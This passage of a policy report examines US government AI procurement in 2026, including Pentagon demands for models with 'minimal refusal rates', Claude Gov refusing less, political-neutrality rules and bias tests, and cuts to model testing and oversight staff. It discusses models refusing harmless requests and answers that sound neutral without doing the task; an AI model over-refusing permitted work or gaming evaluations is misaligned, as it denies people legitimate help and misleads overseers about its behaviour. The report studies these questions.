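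Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to think the company could keep even its technical protections only while the Pentagon preferred its models to those of a more permissive supplier. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". In the same meeting he predicted that a rival, probably xAI, would accept anything the government wanted. He was guessing, so the remark is not evidence of what xAI signed.

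### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to bring a similar term into civilian purchasing through clause 552.239-7001. The first draft, public by early March 2026, went beyond a right to any lawful use by barring AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A developer can grant a right of use by signing the contract, but may have to change the model or its filters to comply with a ban on refusals.

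GSA extended the deadline for comments on that draft to 3 April and published a revised version in June. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that contractors thought the revision was better but still wanted changes. GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline.

Many of the complaints were about responsibility for other companies' models. Palantir, which builds outside models into its platforms, objected to answering for systems it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia warned that the draft could exclude open models altogether, because a publisher that gives its model away has no relationship with the government and can't take on contractual duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) also quotes a contractors' coalition whose members said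 they could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop commercial providers from having people review content. Some companies warned that they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) summarizes the final text of the clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not a contractor's purely internal use of AI. Its main purpose is to protect the data. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run the model. GSA also made some concessions on open models by defining them separately and not making contractors pass on the requirements about an open model's origin and ownership.

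Where the clause applies, it takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and supplier policies, including usage policies. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule in a revision set for 6 November. Until then, an agency ordering from the schedule generally had to accept any usage policy already in the master agreement.

The precedence rule decides only which document prevails when two conflict. It doesn't by itself entitle an agency to any lawful use or forbid a model to refuse. If a developer's policy bans automated legal advice, for example, the clause overrides that ban only if it separately entitles the agency to that use. The precedence rule alone therefore doesn't show that the first draft's ban on refusals is now in force. The text may also change again, because GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its existing rules and still has to complete a formal rulemaking.

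The history of the clause also shows that suppliers can influence a buyer's terms. GSA invited comments from the whole industry, and companies as large as Microsoft and Nvidia objected in public. The Pentagon instead negotiated with each developer separately and mostly in private, so Anthropic had to refuse alone while its competitors could take its place.

### Which developers changed their terms

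OpenAI changed its position most clearly, going from ruling out weapons work to accepting all lawful purposes in less than a year. Anthropic's exclusion probably sped up OpenAI's deal, but OpenAI was already negotiating while Anthropic's talks were failing, so it may have seen an opportunity as well as a threat.

Anthropic was also willing to drop most of its restrictions, but it lost its place with the Pentagon over the two it kept. The terms for Google, xAI and the other suppliers of the classified networks allow "lawful operational use". The rest of the wording is secret, so Google or xAI may have obtained exceptions like OpenAI's.

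| Developer | Earlier terms for the Pentagon | Terms after the demand for any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its usage policies applied and ruled out weapons | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and its own technical safeguards |
| Anthropic | A usage policy looser than its commercial one | Offered to drop all but two restrictions; no agreement |
| Google | Mostly undisclosed | Lawful operational use on classified networks; other terms undisclosed |
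| xAI | Mostly undisclosed | Lawful operational use on classified networks; other terms undisclosed |

All these changes concern government contracts, and none is evidence that a developer loosened its rules for ordinary customers. OpenAI also promised in its agreement to run classifiers and provide cleared staff for a military customer. It took on that work to preserve some limits after giving up the right to set them by contract.

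## Model behaviour: refusals and political neutrality

A contract can entitle the Pentagon to use a model for any lawful purpose, but the model may still refuse. Normally only the developer can change that, by retraining the model or altering the software around it. Requirements about a model's behaviour are therefore a buyer's most direct way to affect what a developer builds. Since 2025, US officials have asked for models that refuse less often and for models that are politically neutral.

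### How developers change refusals

Most refusals come from training. Developers give a model many requests and reward it for helping with acceptable ones and declining dangerous ones. The model applies what it has learned to new requests, so it sometimes declines a harmless one that resembles a dangerous one. A developer can reduce refusals by rewarding the model in further training for helping with requests it used to decline. This may also change its behaviour on other subjects, so the developer has to test it again.

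A developer can also loosen or remove the filters around a model for one customer without changing the model. The quickest way to change how a model behaves is to rewrite its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before every conversation. A developer can do this in an afternoon, but the model won't always follow the instructions.

A lower refusal rate can mean that a model refuses fewer harmless requests or that it helps with more dangerous ones. Suppose users send a model 1,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous and should be refused. The model refuses 40 of the dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, a refusal rate of 6%. If the developer stops it from refusing the 20 harmless requests, the rate falls to 4% and the model still helps with 10 dangerous requests. If the developer instead lets through 20 more dangerous requests, the rate also falls to 4%, but the model now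 helps with 30.

Whether a refusal is a mistake can also depend on who is asking. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes an exchange in which the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Few people would want it to help a stranger with that. But choosing targets is a lawful part of some officers' jobs, so the Pentagon could regard the same refusal as a defect.

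### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a version of its technology that would rarely refuse requests. The evidence is a version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, numbered P00003, which the government released in the outlet's freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined in the agreement as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document is heavily redacted, and the legible parts don't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

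OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this was the final text. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, called it an earlier draft that the Pentagon had proposed. He said OpenAI rejected the wording and "has never agreed" to such language, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no definite date. Meanwhile, Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, had offered to explain how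 the mistake happened and then stopped answering questions.

OpenAI and the government also signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day but doesn't establish which text it accepted. A records office could easily release the wrong draft. OpenAI's denial is specific enough that publishing the signed contract would confirm or disprove it. The Pentagon's denial is narrower. Its spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would still be true if OpenAI had signed the clause and a later version had replaced it.

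OpenAI signed a later version of the contract on 27 February, for work on classified networks. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it. OpenAI therefore still had work to do on models of that name, but outsiders can't see how the contract now defines them.

The record establishes that the department made the request, because OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the department, but it shows almost nothing about what OpenAI built. Even a signed clause would have been weak evidence of that, since "minimal" sets no specific limit on refusals. OpenAI could also have reduced refusals without a clause, simply because its customer wanted it to.

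Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". But a department might also use it if its staff kept running into pointless refusals.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the February signing, rules out supplying models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. It also says the company was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. These promises exclude the most extreme version of what Khlaaf fears, but they would still allow a model that has had safety training and refuses far less than the commercial ChatGPT. To check whether the supplied model does refuse less, someone with access to a classified network would have to give both models the same requests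 and sort the refusals into justified and mistaken ones.

Nothing in the released text extends the request to the models that OpenAI sells to the public.

### Four government versions

Anthropic had already advertised fewer refusals when it announced Claude Gov, saying that the models handled classified material better because they "refuse less" when working with it. It said the models were also better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, interpreting cybersecurity data, and working in languages important to national security, and that it had built them on direct feedback from its government customers.

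The best public evidence that government demand changed a frontier model's behaviour comes from Claude Gov's developer. The Pentagon was using the model by March 2025, ten months before Hegseth's memo. The change appears to have come from ordinary talks with a customer rather than a formal requirement.

Anthropic's customers probably saw the refusals it describes as mistakes. A document marked secret may be a leak if someone gives it to a commercial model, but analysts on classified networks handle such documents routinely. Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it didn't say how much less the models refuse or whether they also refuse less on other subjects. The change was limited to Claude Gov, which only people working in classified environments can use.

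OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company and was defending its own deal. Still, the description roughly fits Claude Gov, whose monitor could score prompts but not block them.

ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's product for GenAI.mil, follows an earlier government product, ChatGPT Gov, which existed by June 2025. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". OpenAI doesn't explain whether it retrained the model to support those uses or only adjusted the software around it. The product is for paperwork, such as summarizing policies and reviewing contracts. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use the portal's models for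 combat. Models seldom refuse requests like drafting a travel policy, so ChatGPT Mil gives OpenAI much less reason to change refusals than the Mission Models do.

Gemini for Government seems to differ least from what companies buy. Fortune (2026) calls the Gemini on GenAI.mil "a specialized military version", but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it gives staff "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". Both descriptions can be true if the specialized part is the secure cloud and its data controls. Google Cloud promises never to train its public models on the department's data, and OpenAI makes a similar promise. These promises rule out one form of spillover, in which commercial models learn from what soldiers type into the government versions.

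xAI (2025) launched its government product in July 2025 with the commercial Grok 4 and an offer of custom models for national security. By December the company was describing its systems as "specially designed" for military users, in xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025). It also promised a family of "government-optimized" models for classified work and access to live information from the social network X. xAI didn't say what it had optimized. These are sales announcements, and a company selling to the military has an obvious reason to make its product sound tailor-made. Only Anthropic named a specific change in refusals.

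### Rules on political neutrality

President Trump made political neutrality a purchase requirement on 23 July 2025 with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He told agencies to buy only language models built on two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

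Trump gave the example of a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. That is a clear factual error that a developer can fix. Other cases are harder, because the order's account of DEI includes incorporating "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism into a model. A developer might wonder whether an accurate summary of research on unconscious bias counts as truthful or ideological.

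However, suppliers can easily satisfy the order's neutrality principle by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A supplier that breaks the contract and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time may have to pay the agency's costs of removing the model.

The White House budget office had 120 days to write detailed guidance and took three weeks longer. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, requires agencies to ask suppliers for four things:

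- the usage policy
- a summary of the model, its training or its data, usually called a "card"
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers, for which a general inbox is enough

Leading developers already publish most of this information. Agencies may ask for more, including the results and methods of bias evaluations and any changes a developer made to comply with foreign regulations. But the budget office does not require these additional requests, and it set no minimum score for models. Hickok (2026) criticized the office for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable.

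The guidance could still affect a model through complaints. Agencies must let their staff report answers that violate the principles, and they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier with a large contract might then adjust its model, or at least the system prompt for that agency. But the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

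Hegseth's January 2026 memo went further for the military by banning models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It also ordered objectivity benchmarks within 90 days, which would give developers a training target that a request for documents does not provide.

Such benchmarks would be difficult to write. Mark Dalton, a policy director quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called the 90 days unrealistic and asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Officials can check a model's figure for a missile's range, but they have no correct answer to compare with its assessment of what a foreign government plans to do with the missile. Experienced analysts disagree about such questions for reasons unrelated to party politics.

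Without a benchmark, officials must judge for themselves what counts as ideological. On 12 January, three days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced that Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* described Grok as "noted for its partisan" slant. Developers could reasonably have concluded that the department was more worried about some kinds of bias than others.

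The Pentagon's next step was closer to the budget office's approach. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials a memo with three templates. Officials use the first to choose how much information to demand, the second to tell bidders which documents to submit, and the third as contract language. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to its own purchase. As Harper describes it, bidders have to supply evidence of neutrality, much of which they will have written themselves.

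### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Both companies published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a question about the US border might use the language of racism, invasion, or neither.

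Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The grading covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining political questions without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

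OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so it doesn't show how often the model's answers to political questions are biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published five weeks later, compared six models using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model scored well for even-handedness if it helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

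| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four models are too close to rank. GPT-5 did worse here than its improvement on OpenAI's own test might suggest. However, Anthropic ran GPT-5 without a system prompt and gave Claude its latest system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledged that such differences could affect the results.

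Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic therefore had GPT-5 grade a sample too, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for an answer that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

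Both companies treat refusals as a form of bias. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. A developer that wants a good score therefore has a reason to make its model answer more political questions, even when refusing both sides equally would also be neutral.

Neither test does much to measure truthfulness, the first principle in Trump's order. A model could get full marks for even-handedness on Anthropic's test by writing equally persuasive essays for a true claim and a false one. Grok's 96% also seems inconsistent with Defense One's description of the model. Anthropic tested only single answers to short requests, so it could miss a chatbot that helps both sides equally with essays but volunteers partisan opinions elsewhere.

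### Whether the order caused the work

The order came before both publications, but much of the work behind Anthropic's began before the order. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on traits such as discussing politics without taking strong partisan stances. It has reported assessments of political bias for each new model since February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order. Fortune corrected its article *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025), which had originally misstated when and why the training began.

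OpenAI's case is less clear. It called its evaluation the result of "a months-long effort" and didn't mention the order, so the work could have begun before or after the order was issued on 23 July. But GPT-5 came out in early August 2025, about two weeks after the order, which was too late for the order to have shaped much of the model's original training. The order is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 30% improvement.

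Politics may still have influenced when and how much the companies published. Roytburg describes unusually strong pressure on Anthropic that autumn. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology, and Amodei complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. A comparison in which Claude scored about as well as Grok was a useful reply. Anthropic had also recently added its even-handedness rules to Claude's system prompt. That change was quick enough to have been a response to the pressure, but the company updates the prompt regularly.

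Ordinary customers also gave developers a reason to make their models more politically neutral. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change in instructions made many models more neutral, and users trusted them more. A company that wants subscribers from both parties would try this even if it never sold to the government. Comparing government suppliers with other developers does little to separate the two motives, since the leading American developers all had federal business or wanted it.

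Developers may also have influenced the government. When the budget office listed the evaluations that agencies could request, it gave the example of testing "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Anthropic uses this method and had described it in detail four weeks earlier. Officials may have got the idea elsewhere, since paired questions are an obvious way to test for bias. Either way, Anthropic will already have such results if agencies start asking for them.

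These changes reached the public, unlike Claude Gov's reduced refusals. OpenAI measured the general GPT-5 models in ChatGPT, and Anthropic trained the traits into its commercial models. But the instructions in Claude's system prompt apply only on Anthropic's own platforms. Companies that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own views, within the usage policy, so an agency that buys one of those products can't assume it will behave like the model Anthropic tested.

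## Deployment speed and the time left for testing

An agency has to test a model to learn how it will behave in the agency's own systems, and testing delays its use. Deployment speed is the time from the decision to buy until daily use. A buyer can shorten that time by clearing queues, testing more efficiently or testing less, and the number of days doesn't show which of these it did.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, distinguish accreditation, in which officials decide whether a system would endanger the network that hosts it, from capability evaluation, in which testers find out whether the system does what its supplier claims and how it fails. Accreditation ends in an authorization to operate, and a single authorization can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting one in less than six months,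 and offices that should have accepted another office's review often repeated it in full.

Suppose a purchase takes 400 days, of which 40 go to testing the model and the rest to waiting for signatures and repeating other offices' reviews. Halving those other 360 days would save 180 days and keep every test, while dropping all the tests would save 40.

Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, but he and Kane want faster accreditation. They propose that the department provisionally approve models that change often and then monitor them, while keeping capability evaluation as a separate check.

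Some delays protect people unintentionally, because commercial customers find faults in a model while it waits in a government queue, at no cost to the department. A buyer that takes every model within 30 days gives up most of that help. But commercial customers don't choose targets or read secret cables, so they would miss many of the faults that matter most to a military.

### Hegseth's orders

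Hegseth's January 2026 memo did not separate the two kinds of check. He told the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list that included authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles, although the literal instruction is to remove whatever slows testing down, which hiring more testers would do. Hegseth used similar wording in a speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and added that "we are blowing up these barriers", so an official who wanted to skip a test could cite either the memo or the speech.

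CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, had to set metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" on the seven Pace-Setting Projects and focus on them in its monthly reports to the deputy secretary. The Council on Foreign Relations describes similar scorecards in the Pentagon's wider purchasing reforms that track how long it takes to award contracts and deliver products. A project leader who spends two extra weeks finding a serious fault will look slower in such a report. The benefit of finding the fault will appear only if someone also measures the harm avoided, which is the problem described in the multitask model.

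In the memo, Hegseth also tells staff that the dangers of slowness "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. The sentence would be fairly ordinary if he meant agreement between offices, as the word can mean in a large bureaucracy, but alarming if he meant how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Many readers, including the officials who have to apply the memo, will assume the second meaning because the memo is a strategy for AI.

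The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that no statute imposes. Some testing of major weapons programmes is required by statute, so the board can't waive it. Many of the other testing requirements are the department's own policy. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires realistic testing and senior approval before the military fields an autonomous weapon. Because it is not a statute, the memo's wording appears to let the board waive parts of it, though the board might not do so.

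Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo mentions no compensating controls (substitute safeguards) for these waivers. If the board waived a pre-deployment test, for example, it could compensate by limiting the model to 500 users for a month and having someone read the logs. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer now has a comparable power to waive any requirement of its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses.

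### The military case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to hurry. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom have tried to buy military AI faster.

Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine uses AI-enabled drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. Such an advantage may last only months before the enemy counters it. Traditional weapons buying is far too slow to keep up. The US Air Force, for example, conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. Ukrainian units can instead buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products. Suppliers reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review first,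 though few details of it are public.

Ukraine's experience is more persuasive for drones than for language models. A drone crew usually learns quickly whether the drone hit its target, so each use in battle also serves as a test, but an analyst may never find out that a language model left an important report out of a summary.

In August 2023 the Pentagon began its Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months, instead of the usual several years. The Pentagon promised to keep to its existing policies on testing and ethics, but Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how officials were to apply them on such a short schedule. They raise the same doubt about Hegseth's memo.

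The British approach leaves more time. Since 2024 the Ministry of Defence has allowed up to five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, and it prefers to deliver a basic version early and then improve it. In November 2025 it launched a trial of the AI Model Arena, a shared platform that compares models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. With benchmarks like these in place, testers can start on the day a new model arrives, so the work on testing also makes deployment faster.

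Supporters of speed can also point out that longer testing won't bring certainty. Engineers can expect a conventional machine to give the same result for the same input, and they have refined their tests for such machines over decades. Tests of a machine-learning system give only a partial picture of how it might fail, however long they last, so a buyer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states should keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims.

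A commentary published by the Hudson Institute defends the waiver board on different grounds. It attributes the Pentagon's slowness to thousands of internal rules that no law requires, and supports the board because its job is to overrule the bureaucracy instead of adding another layer to it. The argument is strong if most of those rules protect nobody, but the board still has to work out which ones do protect people.

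### The objections

Tillipman doubts that the department has enough people left to make that judgment. In *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), she argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception", just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the purchasing workforce. Losing experienced staff does more damage to a system of waivers than to a system of rules, because waivers depend much more on individual judgment, while a rule works even when the official applying it is new or overworked.

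Another objection is that skipping tests often doesn't save time. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) found little evidence that testing requirements cause the Pentagon's long delays. Toh and Gledhill write that former purchasing leaders have blamed many of those delays on too little testing. Gledhill studies military spending at the Stimson Center, a think tank.

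In 2018 the U.S. Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $22 billion to develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. Four years later, auditors found that officials still hadn't defined how well the headset had to work for soldiers to accept it. Seven years and $1.5 billion after the award, the Army had no effective prototype. Deciding early what counted as a pass might have saved years. This kind of delay should be less serious for AI software, because replacing a model takes much less time than redesigning a headset. The greater danger with a model is that people use it for months before anyone notices a fault.

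Three months before Hegseth's memo, Toh and Gledhill criticised a Senate defence bill. One section would have created a testing route that relied substantially on suppliers to test their own products. It would also have blurred the line between developmental tests, which find design flaws early, and operational tests, which show whether a weapon works in realistic combat conditions.

Testing can also be made faster without weakening it. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in its purchasing plans, test in repeated rounds and regularly collect user feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

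### Who is left to test

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether weapons work. In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI memo, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office. He said an internal review had found redundant work there that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

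GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025 and 30 a month later. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, but also puts the final figure at 30. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts. Its cyber assessment programme had dropped from ten posts to five and recovered to nine, while land warfare had dropped from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

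The office also oversaw fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the removals weren't a loss of oversight, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged the programmes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, or had programmes in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The staff have an interest in a larger office, but the auditors reached a similar conclusion about its capacity.

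The office often does not oversee new technology at all. The Pentagon has a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding, called the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. Congress had asked the office to explain how the cuts affected its testing, but it missed the deadline and had still not replied in May.

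None of this is specific to frontier AI. The office oversees weapons programmes, while most people on GenAI.mil use it to write memos. Kane and Chaudhry say the office hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, so it might have struggled to test them even at full strength.

The job of assessing AI falls more naturally to the Responsible AI Division inside CDAO. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. Even if only one in ten needed a serious evaluation, each of the three staff members would have had about a dozen to do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the division's role as both building trust through rigorous testing and reducing barriers to adoption.

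CDAO used to report to the Pentagon's deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The same official can therefore supervise an evaluation and waive the requirement for it. This could speed up sensible decisions, but a tester who objects to a waiver now has to disagree with the official who oversees their office.

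Reducing checks has not reliably made deployment faster. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects and had said nothing about the projects' progress. New models have also reached GenAI.mil late. Deployment also depends on computing hardware, engineers with security clearances and usable data, which a waiver doesn't provide.

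Kane and Chaudhry also argue that soldiers won't use tools they don't trust. Some evidence for this comes from an air combat research programme in which expert test pilots often overrode an AI system too early because its tactics were unfamiliar, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Office staff seem less cautious, since GenAI.mil gained 1.5 million users in about six months, and misplaced trust may be the bigger problem among them.

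### A June order for speed and assurance

In June 2026 President Trump asked the national security agencies for both speed and careful testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". Its public text sets no one-month deadline for deployment, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it does. The 30-day deadline comes from Hegseth's memo.

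Trump also required AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), he dropped the several layers of pre-deployment review that his predecessor's memorandum had required. Standard methods could replace some of that protection if someone has the staff and money to use them. Trump provided no new funds, and made a planned AI test range depend on what Congress appropriates.

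One clause could slow updates. Agencies must ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives officials a chance to test each new version before it replaces the old one. But the clause applies to repairs too, so a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

### Developers' own tests

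The Pentagon's haste could lead officials to press a developer to finish safety testing sooner, or to rely on the developer's test results because they can't produce enough of their own.

Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon already commonly relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. That seems to conflict with the California court's finding that cloud providers and the Pentagon ran their own evaluations of every new Claude model. Both can be true if the Pentagon could evaluate the models of one supplier but not of eight. In that case, a fault that a developer misses is now more likely to reach military users.

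Developers and government evaluators also test for different things. A developer can test for dangerous behaviour in general, but it rarely has the classified data needed to test performance on a particular military job. In a 2024 evaluation by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. More testing at a developer's headquarters would not have produced that comparison.

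Direct pressure to finish sooner is harder to find in the Pentagon's rules because the 30-day period begins only at public release. Some pressure does come from preparing the government version while the final tests are still running.

Outsiders can date a release much more easily than a safety test. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025 and GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July 2026, with other versions in between. Kane and Chaudhry say that frontier models generally change every few months. But outsiders can't use the interval between releases to infer how long the tests last, because one team can test a finished model while another trains its successor. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks might have tested each one for anywhere from six days to six months.

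To see whether tests are getting shorter, outsiders would need to know when the developer settled on the final version of a model, when testers first received it and when it went on sale. They would also need to know what the testers did, because a shorter test isn't always weaker. Automated tools can now do overnight what once took a team weeks, but they help less with faults that appear only after people have worked with a model for a long time.

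### Customers, rivals and investors

Anthropic's case roughly separates the Pentagon's influence from other pressures. The company lost its Pentagon business in March 2026 but kept releasing models. By the time of its prospectus that autumn, more than 80% of its revenue came from models no more than six months old, most of which must have been released after it lost that business. So a frontier developer can release models quickly without the Pentagon's deadline.

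Companies that buy AI have much more influence because they switch to better models so quickly. Six months of testing before release would use up most of the time in which a model earns its revenue. But customers can only switch to a better model if a rival offers one, so their influence is hard to separate from competition between developers. Patrick Opet of JPMorgan blamed competition in his letter to software suppliers, though as a buyer he had some reason to blame competition before blaming customers.

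Rivalry also affects work that no customer sees. A developer that uses its newest model for its own research gains an advantage before selling it to anyone. Pressure from customers alone would give a developer little reason to hurry a model it didn't intend to sell. Competition may give it one, if Mowshowitz is right to read Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that the company needs AI-driven research to keep up with its rivals.

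Investors want growth, which favours frequent releases, but they also lose money when a release goes badly. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower summer partly to models that users disliked. Despite investors' desire for growth, Anthropic paused its general releases of new frontier models soon after going public. A leading developer with fast-growing revenue can pause more easily than one trying to catch up, so the pause is weak evidence about what its rivals would do.

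### Government access before release

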